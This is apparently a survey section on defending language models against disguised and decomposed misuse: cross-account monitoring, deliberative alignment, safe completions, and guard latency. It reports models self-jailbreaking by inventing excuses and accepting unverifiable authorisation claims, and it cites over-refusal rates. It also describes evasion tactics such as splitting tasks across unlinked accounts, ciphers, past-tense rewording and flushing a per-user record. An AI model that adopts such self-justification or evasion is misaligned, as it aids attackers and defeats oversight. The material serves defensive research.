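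The results for the practical defences may also be too pessimistic. Four of them used the same small judge, a model with 2 billion parameters, and several acceptable policies blocked nothing. Setting the thresholds with hindsight on the 11 families helped little under the 1% cap, where the best policy still let through 96% of attacks. The number of harmless lookalikes made more difference. With one for each attack request, two acceptable policies held the attacks' first-attempt success rates to 40% and 65%, although these rose to 84% and 100% with five attempts.

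The 1% cap may be the strictest assumption, because it applies only to harmless requests that match part of an attack. In one simulated mix of traffic, these made up 0.061% of harmless requests. The exact list with one shared record blocks a quarter of them, which would be about 0.016% of all harmless traffic, a smaller share than Anthropic's weapons classifiers refuse.

Sun and colleagues make this calculation too, but warn that it can understate the burden a defence places on users. They have a point, since someone whose job depends on such requests would lose a quarter of them. But a developer might reasonably accept that loss to prevent severe harms. The developer would still need to list the harmful tasks and their parts in advance, which is hard to imagine for a subject as broad as computer security.

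### How often accounts stay unlinked

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often attackers keep their accounts unlinked. Sun and colleagues point out that public collections of chatbot conversations don't show which accounts belong together or who combines the answers. Companies' misuse reports can't provide an estimate either, because they describe only the operations that investigators managed to piece together.

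Some attackers leave enough traces to be detected. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and split the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

The researchers built a monitor that tries to detect attacks while they are happening. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 85% of attacks while flagging 4.3% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor had to flag 9.0% of harmless conversations to catch as many attacks.

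Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variations of the same prompt even after switching accounts. This is encouraging evidence that requests from separate accounts can sometimes be linked.

The monitor's 4.3% false-alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking, and its advantage over the ordinary monitor shrank as harmless traffic grew. The harmless conversations were general coding and web tasks rather than requests for the same parts as the attacks, so some of the monitor's success may have come from recognising the subject matter. When Sun and colleagues adapted the design to their own test, with a smaller judge and closely matched harmless requests, the version that met both caps blocked nothing.

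### Keeping a record of each user

Linking requests is much easier when an attacker uses only one account. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) assumed that a service could trace all requests to a single user, and asked how much a record of past requests would help. Their method, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, generates questions that a weak model gets wrong, a strong model refuses, and a strong model without safeguards can answer. Only 50 of 4,800 candidate biology questions passed the filtering. The researchers also made a cybersecurity set.

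These requirements make it possible to measure uplift, the extra success that the strong model gives an attacker who already has the weak one:

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

Without the second term, a benchmark could count an attack as dangerous even if a freely available model would have given the same answer. On the biology questions, the weak model did about as well as guessing.

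GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of these questions correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused less consistently, splitting did no better than the best jailbreak (65.6% compared with 67.3%). The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers were probably guesses, and both models are now old. Still, the pattern suggests that better refusal of open requests makes splitting more attractive relative to jailbreaks.

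The split requests were also harder to detect one at a time than jailbreaks were. The guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on the split requests, little better than chance, and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

One proposed defence keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent, which would let an attacker push harmful requests out of the record by sending ordinary ones. False alarms still rose considerably when harmful requests were a small part of a user's traffic.

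Many business customers insist on zero data retention, meaning that the developer stores none of their conversations, which makes this kind of record difficult to keep. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5 because serious misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts. Customers generally understood the reason, but many in regulated industries found it hard to use a model on those terms.

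Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's compromise. The company opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for patterns of misuse. When the systems find one, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team to investigate. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that these cases contain no prompts or replies, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

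Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI is developing to look for misuse across related interactions. It sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the text the signal is based on.

Such systems should work best inside a company, where employees and software agents use the same accounts for months. The security team can also ask an employee to explain a strange series of requests, which gives it evidence beyond the requests themselves. An attacker who spreads requests across several companies or personal accounts would be harder to catch, particularly if each company can review only its own records. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so we can't say how well the system works.

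### Identity checks, fees and restricted access

The missing information is about people, so a developer could try to get it by verifying users' identities. If each person could have only one account, all the thief's requests would be in one record, and a monitor could judge them together without blaming strangers. But several people could still cooperate, and one person could divide the work among competing services that don't share records.

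Stolen accounts are a particular problem because they come with the real owner's identity and harmless history, so a rule that trusts regular users would also trust the thief. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own. Anthropic's system therefore looks for signs of stolen credentials as well as harmful projects.

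Fees for new accounts would make retries more expensive, but probably not enough to deter a serious attacker. In the test on unseen families, attackers allowed five attempts at each part used an average of 3.5 to 5.4 accounts per task, depending on the defence. At $20 per account, that would add roughly $70 to $110 per task. This might deter a student, but it would matter little to a thief expecting to sell a company's data. Fees should discourage misuse more when each attempt is worth little or when the attacker needs thousands of accounts.

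A service that restricts access to a part that an attack needs, as OpenAI does for much of the help with exploits, doesn't have to recognise the attack. By the first formula, the best part to restrict is the one that the fewest harmless users need. This is promising for a specialised step in making a weapon, but not for the data thief's steps, which are all things that administrators do every day.

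For an agent, it may be better to intervene when it acts than when it receives a request. The thief's plan fails if the company's systems don't let the agent send files to an unapproved server, even if every request looked innocent. Sun and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover measures such as restricted tools and isolated environments. These measures can't help when the attacker needs only the text of the answers and carries out the task elsewhere.

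## Training the model to recognise disguised requests

Many disguised requests fit inside a single conversation, where the answering model has read everything the user wrote. Developers can train the model to make better use of that text, though no training can help it detect a theft spread over accounts that nobody can link. The oldest training method is to show the model examples of refusals.

### Learning from examples

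In basic refusal training, people or programs label many requests as harmful or harmless, and the model is trained to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. The model isn't shown the rule behind the labels, so it has to infer one. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives this as one reason why models refuse harmless requests and comply with jailbreaks. Another reason it gives is that older models had to respond immediately, without first reasoning through difficult requests.

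A model can learn the wrong rule and still do well in training. Suppose nearly all the harmful security questions in the examples mention stealing, and nearly all the harmless ones mention a job. A model that reacts only to those cues will get almost every example right. It will also help a thief who claims to test networks for a living, and it may turn away a shopkeeper who asks how criminals steal card numbers. Real training sets are more varied, but they can contain similar, subtler cues. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to make refusals more constructive, summarises recent criticism that refusal training relies on "surface-level refusal behavior".

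Adding disguised requests to the examples makes such shortcuts less useful, but the developer has to think of the disguises first.

### Teaching the model the rules

In December 2024, OpenAI published a method called deliberative alignment, which it had used on its o-series reasoning models. These models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The method teaches them the text of OpenAI's safety rules and how to apply it:

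1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model many requests, each with the written rules for the relevant kind of harm. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
3. A judging model that can also read the rules filters out the bad examples.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what is left, which is the request, the reasoning and the answer.
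5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and the judging model scores the answers against the rules.

The model learns the rules mainly because of the deletion in step 4, after which it has to produce reasoning about them without having them in its input. Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which answers to reward, and the model was trained only on the results. Deliberative alignment also needs no answers written by people, which makes it easier to extend to new subjects.

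In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for a way to take payments that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model, o1, decodes the message in its chain of thought and notes there that the user wants to avoid the police and is trying to trick it. It then refuses. Unlike back-translation, this method doesn't need a second model that can read the cipher, because the same model decodes and judges the request.

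OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing jailbreaks while also answering harmless questions that sound alarming. All four models are now old. The commentary *On Deliberative Alignment* soon pointed out that the jailbreaks in the test had been designed against models that don't reason about safety rules. The test could therefore show that the method stopped existing attacks, but not how it would do against attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

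Smaller developers often use a cheaper version, in which a strong reasoning model writes the examples and a weaker model learns from them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students of up to 14 billion parameters. A stronger teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student, and a very weak one cut the 14-billion-parameter student's general ability scores by about half.

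The student models learned to reason in their teachers' style but still gave unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang had them answer each harmful request eight times. For many requests that a student had answered unsafely on a single try, more than half of the eight answers were safe. A user who gets a refusal from such a model may therefore only need to resend the request to get an unsafe answer.

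To find out where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each student's activations with those of the same model before the safety training:

similarity = (h(after) · h(before)) / (|h(after)| × |h(before)|)

Here h(after) and h(before) are vectors listing the two models' activations at the last token of the same request and answer. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the bars give each vector's length. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was usually higher for unsafe answers, which suggests that training had changed the model less in those cases and that its earlier behaviour persisted.

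Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose between answers. Their system writes eight and keeps the one with the lowest similarity, which reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. They describe the loss of general ability as minimal, but scores fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge. The system also needs resources to write the extra answers and keep a second copy of the model. A developer of a small model might do better to put those resources into more varied training.

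### Judging what the answer would enable

A model can reason carefully about the rules and still give inconsistent answers if the rules only let it comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* with o3, an OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment. They asked it for technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. When they worded the question like an engineering exercise, o3 answered in full. When they opened the prompt by asking how to do this and then requested the same details, o3 refused. Its reasoning in the first case hardly considered safety, because nothing in the wording suggested a harmful purpose.

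OpenAI's alternative, safe completions, trains a model to judge what its reply would let someone do instead of guessing at the user's intent. When the network tester and the thief send identical messages, the model doesn't have to decide which of them is asking, as a refusal-trained model does. It might explain how this kind of flaw arises, how to check whether a system has it and how to fix it, but leave out the working exploit. The thief then gains little from lying about his job. Vetted access is still useful because the honest tester gets some help but not the exploit.

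Yuan and colleagues changed OpenAI's rules on crime to fit this approach. Under the old rules, the model had to refuse anything close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new ones, a reply breaks the rules if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, for example by troubleshooting a plan or giving detailed steps. The model may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves use, but not a guide to stealing a car. Obvious intent still matters. The model must refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone, even if it could give the same general information to anybody else.

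Training starts much as in deliberative alignment, except that the examples contain three kinds of response: a full answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, two models score each reply from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply can earn helpfulness points directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives. The safety score is 0 for a serious violation, 1 for full compliance and somewhere in between for a minor lapse. The numbers below are invented to illustrate which replies score highest under the formula when the network tester asks for an exploit.

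| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A general explanation with one risky detail | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A general explanation and advice on fixing the flaw | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |

The best reply under this reward is safe and useful, and no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that a helpful reply with a small violation can earn a higher reward than a bare refusal, so the model may sometimes take a small risk that a refusal-trained model would avoid.

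In a controlled experiment at OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe replies than the refusal version when the intent was unclear (dual-use prompts), and about as many overall when it was clearly malicious. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about crime, although its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful.

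OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, its first model trained on safe completions. GPT-5's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so safe completions probably account for only part of that gain. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

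Language models graded the replies in all those tests. Yuan and colleagues also had people compare replies to 2,000 of the prompts, mostly to check the automatic grades. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's rules and used their own judgment.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Comparisons in which its reply was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled version with refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled version with safe completions | 90% | 53% |
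| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The improvement in helpfulness is much clearer than the improvement in safety. It also appears in the automatic grades, where the controlled version's replies to malicious prompts gained more than one point on a four-point helpfulness scale. The scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to a reply that offers safety education, so a model could gain a full point just by explaining its refusals.

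These prompts came from ordinary users. Probably few of them had adjusted their wording to get past this kind of training, so the results are good evidence about unclear requests but weaker evidence about determined attackers. Other developers seem to find the method useful. According to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI uses reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests, and in some domains it uses techniques like those of "Yuan et al.", apparently the same paper.

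Judging replies one at a time still leaves room for decomposition attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes outside testers who split exploit tasks into requests that looked like the defensive or educational work Anthropic's policy allows. In four sessions they got a working exploit, but each time a weaker model had to supply the critical steps.

### Spending more thought on unclear requests

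Reasoning takes time and computing power, and most requests need little reasoning. A model shouldn't have to deliberate over whether to explain how to kill a frozen process. Ideally it would settle clear cases quickly and think longer about a request like the poisoning scene, where the answer depends on the details.

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to do this by charging it for the length of its reasoning:

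reward = correctness − cost × length

In an invented example, a correct decision earns 1 point, every 100 tokens of reasoning subtracts 0.01 points, and the model can reason for either 100 or 1,000 tokens. The extra reasoning hardly helps with clear requests but helps a lot with unclear ones.

| Request | Reasoning | Chance of a correct decision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 tokens | 99% | 0.98 |
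| Clear | 1,000 tokens | 99.5% | 0.895 |
| Unclear | 100 tokens | 70% | 0.69 |
| Unclear | 1,000 tokens | 90% | 0.80 |

Training would push the model towards reasoning briefly about clear requests and at length about unclear ones, without anyone labelling the requests as clear or unclear. There is some reason to expect the longer reasoning to help, since o1's safety improved somewhat when OpenAI let it use more computing power per answer.

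It is hard to decide which judgments count as correct. The students who annotated AIMS agreed only moderately about which difficult prompts were harmful, and a model trained on one person's verdicts would learn to use its extra reasoning to predict that person's verdicts. Rewarding safe and helpful replies avoids part of this problem because reviewers can judge a reply without knowing the user's intent, though they may still disagree about how much detail is too much.

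Longer reasoning also gives a model more room to talk itself into a bad decision.

### Inventing an innocent explanation

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that other developers had trained on harmless data to reason about mathematics, science or code. Yet when asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one of these models invented a cover story for the user, who had not given one. It reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and went on to help.

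Yong and Bach tested open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 openly harmful requests. Fewer than 5% of the requests succeeded before the reasoning training, and between 60% and 95% succeeded afterwards. A request counted as successful if a judging model scored the reply at least 2 out of 5 for harmfulness. This includes mostly unhelpful replies with one useful detail, but they applied the same standard before and after the training.

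Excuses of this kind appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model. In some models the excuse was that the user was curious, a student or a novelist, while in others it was a possible legal exception or a possible benefit of the answer. Self-jailbreaking therefore explains only part of the effect.

The models could still recognise harmful requests. When asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had already identified the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning.

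Yong and Bach looked for an explanation in the activations of one model, s1.1-7B. They found one direction that tracks how harmful the model judges a request to be and another that tracks its readiness to comply. After a sentence containing an excuse, the harmfulness score fell by 2.9 on average and the compliance score rose by 3.1. To check that the excuse was responsible, they had the model rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone, and both scores then barely moved. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse also made the model refuse more often.

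To fix this, Yong and Bach added only 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 science and puzzle examples used to train s1.1-7B, then retrained the model from the start. The retrained model did as well as the original on mathematics and science. They repeated the experiment with a Llama model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Requests | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama-8B | With 50 safety examples |
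|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| Same requests, put in the past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| Same requests, with the start of the reply written for the model | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The safety examples contained only plain harmful requests, so they protect less well against disguised ones. Rephrasing harmful questions in the past tense more than doubled the attack success rate against both retrained models. Even after training on all 1,000 available safety examples, the Llama model still answered 21.4% of the WildJailbreak requests. RECAP, a more elaborate training method, reduced this to 11.3%. Yong and Bach conclude that the training has to include disguised requests too.

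The retrained s1.1-7B also kept making excuses in its reasoning. About 37% of its safe replies came after at least one excuse. Yong and Bach attribute these refusals to the model's lower readiness to comply. That is good enough for most purposes, but an attacker who provides a better excuse than the model's own might still persuade it to comply.

### The order of the reasoning

If a model recognises that a request is harmful but reasons its way into complying, the developer could train it to decide at a fixed point in its reasoning whether to comply. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) is based on this idea. Models trained on mathematics usually restate the problem and then try to solve it. According to the researchers, they do the same with harmful requests, and no step in this process leads to a refusal.

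Prompting alone didn't stop models from complying with harmful requests. The researchers had models consider whether a request was harmful before answering, as in intention analysis. One model called a request for a sexist email unethical and illegal, but then wrote the email because the user had asked for it.

AltTrain trains a model to add a decision between its two usual steps of restating a problem and solving it. After restating the problem in one sentence, the model says whether the request is harmful and why, and then either stops or solves the problem as usual. The training set has about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about an hour on a single graphics processor.

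After the training, the average share of harmful replies from DeepSeek's R1-8B across six tests fell from 83.5% to 4.8%. On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, it fell from 90.8% to 21.2%. R1-7B improved less, and still gave harmful replies to 36.8% of the WildJailbreak requests. The training also reduced the success rate of attacks that lead up to a harmful request gradually over a conversation, from 52.5% to 15%. But that result comes from only ten tasks tried on each of four models, and some of the tasks, such as writing a profane rant about inflation, would do little harm.

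The researchers argue that the restatement has to come first. They suggest that assessing harm immediately is too different from how these models learned to reason, and so reduces their general ability. To test this, they trained versions with one step missing. The figures below are percentages, and "Reasoning" is the average score on three mathematics tests and a programming test.

| Version | Harmful replies, R1-7B | Harmful replies, R1-8B | False refusals, R1-7B | False refusals, R1-8B | Reasoning, R1-7B | Reasoning, R1-8B |
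|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 14.3 | 4.8 | 31.6 | 14.0 | 69.5 | 59.8 |
| No restatement | 1.7 | 1.6 | 20.4 | 14.0 | 70.5 | 56.3 |
| No harm assessment | 31.5 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 19.8 | 71.5 | 59.4 |
| No rule for what to do next | 8.5 | 4.1 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 64.7 | 59.3 |

The harm assessment clearly matters, because both models gave at least twice as many harmful replies without it. The case for restating the problem first is much weaker. Skipping the restatement lowered R1-8B's reasoning score by 3.5 points but raised R1-7B's by one. One of the four tests has only 30 problems, so one extra mistake there lowers the average by 0.8 points. Both models were also safer without the restatement, and neither refused more harmless requests. A developer who cared mostly about safety could reasonably leave the restatement out.

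False refusals are the bigger drawback. Before AltTrain, both models answered nearly all of the harmless requests in this test, which resemble dangerous ones. Afterwards, R1-7B refused almost a third. The results depended heavily on the mix of training examples. With no harmless examples, R1-7B refused 84% of the harmless requests. With 500 harmless examples out of 1,000, it refused only 2% but gave harmful replies 73% of the time, almost as often as before training. Expanding the training set to 3,000 examples worked better, with 2.4% false refusals and 10.4% harmful replies.

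The trained models still sometimes missed a harmful purpose behind a phrase such as "for educational purposes", and sometimes refused a harmless question because it contained the word "kill". Giving the model a fixed place to decide ensures that it makes a decision, but it can still base that decision on surface features.

### Results with the outside filters off

These experiments used small open models. The companies with the strongest models combine several kinds of training that they don't fully describe. These companies' own tests are the best available evidence of what trained judgment can do in those models, provided that the runtime layer isn't responsible for the results.

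Anthropic's September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1 meet that condition. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards around it, and Anthropic removed the extra safeguards for these tests, including the live probes and later review. It sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, and counted how often the reply didn't help with the harm. It also measured how often the model refused harmless requests about the same sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran every test twice, once on the model alone and once with the Claude.ai system prompt.

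| Model | Harmless replies, model alone | Harmless replies, with system prompt | False refusals, model alone | False refusals, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful reply to about one request in 19, more often than any of the older models. With it, the rate fell to about one in 213. The prompt contains only instructions and can't block anything, so the model must already have been able to handle most of the requests it got wrong. Deliberative alignment was supposed to make a model apply safety rules without needing them in the prompt. Anthropic doesn't describe its training that way, but its results suggest that even a very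 capable model still benefits from being reminded of the rules.

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then try to reduce harm by giving practical details close to what it had refused. In one case it wouldn't name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such replies strictly and notes that many of them discouraged drug use. A doctor working with addicts might well prefer them to a refusal. Safe completion is also hardest to get right in replies like these, because the useful information is nearly the same as the risky information.

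Those requests were clearly harmful, so the percentages are little evidence of how the model handles disguised ones. Anthropic's longer tests are more relevant. In these, another Claude model plays a user who follows a written plan to steer the conversation somewhere harmful, sometimes revealing the deception gradually. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 84% of the conversations about child safety without the system prompt and 100% with it. For suicide and self-harm, where the difficulty is often distress rather than deceit, the figures were 60% and 94%. Each subject has its own grading standard, so the figures can't be compared across subjects.

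Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts and found that the model usually refused the most dangerous steps, even when it had gone further into a topic than they liked. In one test of covert political influence, it helped write messages for a social media campaign but wouldn't produce the posting schedule and made-up account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

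But the experts found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes gave way on a point it had earlier refused. It was also somewhat easier than Mythos 5 to persuade with a respectable reason. For instance, it was slightly more willing to write in an extremist character's voice when the request was presented as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness for fiction and role-play in Opus 5. In a separate behavioural test, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, which is a concern in the network tester's case.

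Progress from one model to the next is uneven. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models had. Three months later, reviewers found that Fable 5.1 did not raise such concerns early in some of its conversations.

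## Delay, computing cost and wrongly refused users

Every safeguard needs computation, whether a guard model reads the request or the answering model reasons about it for longer. The developer always pays for that computation, but users notice it only if they have to wait for the result. Two measurements cover the delay, and a third covers the computing cost. The time to the first word runs from when a user sends a request until the reply begins to appear, and the total time runs until the reply is complete. The computing cost is the work the processors do, whether or not anybody is waiting.

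In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay from a small classifier that reads an 8-billion-parameter model's activations and checks every token before the user sees it. The classifier added about 2.3 milliseconds per token, raising the total time for a 1,024-token reply from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. Someone reading along would hardly notice, since the text still appears faster than most people read. The 12% slowdown matters more for an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

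### Where the check happens

The simplest design finishes checking the request before the answering model starts, so the user waits for the whole check before seeing anything. Uber uses this design for its customer-facing agents and also checks the finished reply. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber wants 90% of calls to the guard model to take less than 100 milliseconds. The guard writes only one token, allow or block. About 93% of its input is the same instructions every time, which it can process once and reuse. On a single processor handling 5 to 50 requests a second, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, not counting network delays.

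This time limit affected which model Uber could use. In an earlier comparison, a guard with 3 billion parameters took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The guard that Uber chose took 95 milliseconds and approved at least 99%. A third candidate let through only 7% of a set of generic attacks, compared with 15% for Uber's choice, but it took 150 milliseconds and blocked slightly more customers.

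A developer can avoid much of the delay by starting the guard and the reply at the same time and holding back the text until the guard has finished. If the guard takes 60 milliseconds and the model takes 100 to produce its first word, the user waits no longer than without the guard. The developer pays to generate the beginnings of some replies that the guard then blocks, but this costs little when the guard blocks few requests.

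Checking the reply during streaming is harder because the guard has to keep up with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this with a ratio:

ρ = r / g

The ratio ρ = r/g compares the time the guard needs for a decision, r, with the answering model's average time per token, g. If ρ is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token. The model in Wei and colleagues' test takes about 19 milliseconds per token, so a guard that needs 36 milliseconds has a ratio of 1.9 and can't check every token in time, though it could easily check every sentence.

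*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) simulated such a guard on replies that averaged 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks. Pausing the model for each 36-millisecond check would add 576 milliseconds to the total time. If the model writes the next chunk while the guard checks the previous one, the added time is only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. The first word is delayed more, because the user can't see it until the model has finished the first chunk and the guard has checked it. At 40 tokens per second, writing and checking ten tokens takes 286 milliseconds, compared with 25 milliseconds to write the first token alone.

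Stopping a harmful reply early also saves computation. SentGuard saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful reply, depending on the benchmark, but the total saving would be tiny in ordinary traffic because misuse is rare. Frequent checks also give a guard more chances to make a mistake. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies at some point, which would be far too many for automatic blocking.

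Extra reasoning by the answering model usually delays the first word most, because the model reasons before it replies. At the speed of Wei and colleagues' model, 200 extra tokens would take 3.8 seconds. A faster service would shorten the wait, but the developer would still pay for 200 tokens from its large model. Another four seconds would probably bother someone who wants to kill a frozen process more than someone who has asked for a difficult proof.

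### What a cascade costs

The expected cost of a cascade per request is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and e is the share of requests that the cheap check passes on.

This example uses invented round numbers. An answering model writes 400 tokens per reply, and each token uses one unit of compute and takes 0.02 seconds. The first check uses 1 unit and takes 0.01 seconds, and the second uses 40 units and takes 0.3 seconds. If the first check sends 5% of requests to the second, the cascade uses 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3 units per request on average. The table compares this with 200 tokens of extra reasoning by the answering model. In the last row, the first check flags the doubtful requests.

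| Design | Average extra cost | Share of the cost of a reply | Average delay | Delay on a doubtful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on every request | 40 units | 10% | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Cascade | 3 units | 0.75% | 0.025 s | 0.31 s |
| Extra reasoning on every request | 200 units | 50% | 4 s | 4 s |
| Extra reasoning on doubtful requests | 11 units | 2.75% | 0.21 s | 4.01 s |

Reasoning only about doubtful requests avoids most of the computation, but one user in 20 still waits four seconds. If the developer made the initial check more sensitive, so that it forwarded 20% of requests, the cascade would use 9 units of computation and selective reasoning would use 41. A model that decides when to think longer doesn't need the initial check, but the decision also takes tokens. If it took ten tokens on every request, and the model thought longer about 5% of requests, the total would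 be 20 units.

The cascade costs less to run in all these cases, and real systems can achieve similar savings. Anthropic's probe-based cascade adds only about 1% to computing costs, and the small sequential monitors for split tasks cut costs by 90% compared with rival monitors. But the expensive check in a cascade usually produces only a verdict, while the answering model can use the same reasoning to write a better reply, for example by deciding which chemistry to leave out of the poisoning scene.

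### Guards that reason without writing

Much of the delay and computation in a careful check comes from the reasoning the guard writes before its verdict. GuardReasoner, an existing guard model, writes about 265 tokens of reasoning, which usually nobody reads, and takes 425 to 792 milliseconds per decision, depending on the model's size.

In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained guards to reason in their activations, also called hidden states. An ordinary model chooses a word and takes it as input before choosing the next. REALGUARD instead uses its latest hidden state as the next input. After each round, it estimates the probability that it has reasoned enough, and it stops when this passes 0.7 or after six rounds. The researchers trained it by starting with GuardReasoner and replacing its written reasoning in stages.

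The guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters took 27, 49 and 57 milliseconds per decision, which made them 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner at the same sizes. Their average F1 was 1.0 to 1.8 points higher. An earlier version from August 2026, called LatentGuard, took 38 to 89 milliseconds. These times are averages per input for batches of eight, so a single user might wait longer.

Guards that gave a label without reasoning were about as fast, at 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds. Hidden reasoning was more accurate, with an average F1 1.2 to 2.1 points higher. On disguised and other adversarial prompts, however, written reasoning did better at two of the three sizes. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 93.6 and REALGUARD 92.6, and the gap was nearly three points for the smallest guards. A developer worried about disguises might keep written reasoning for the slower check in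 a cascade. If 5% of requests reach that check, its 792 milliseconds add an average of about 40 milliseconds per request.

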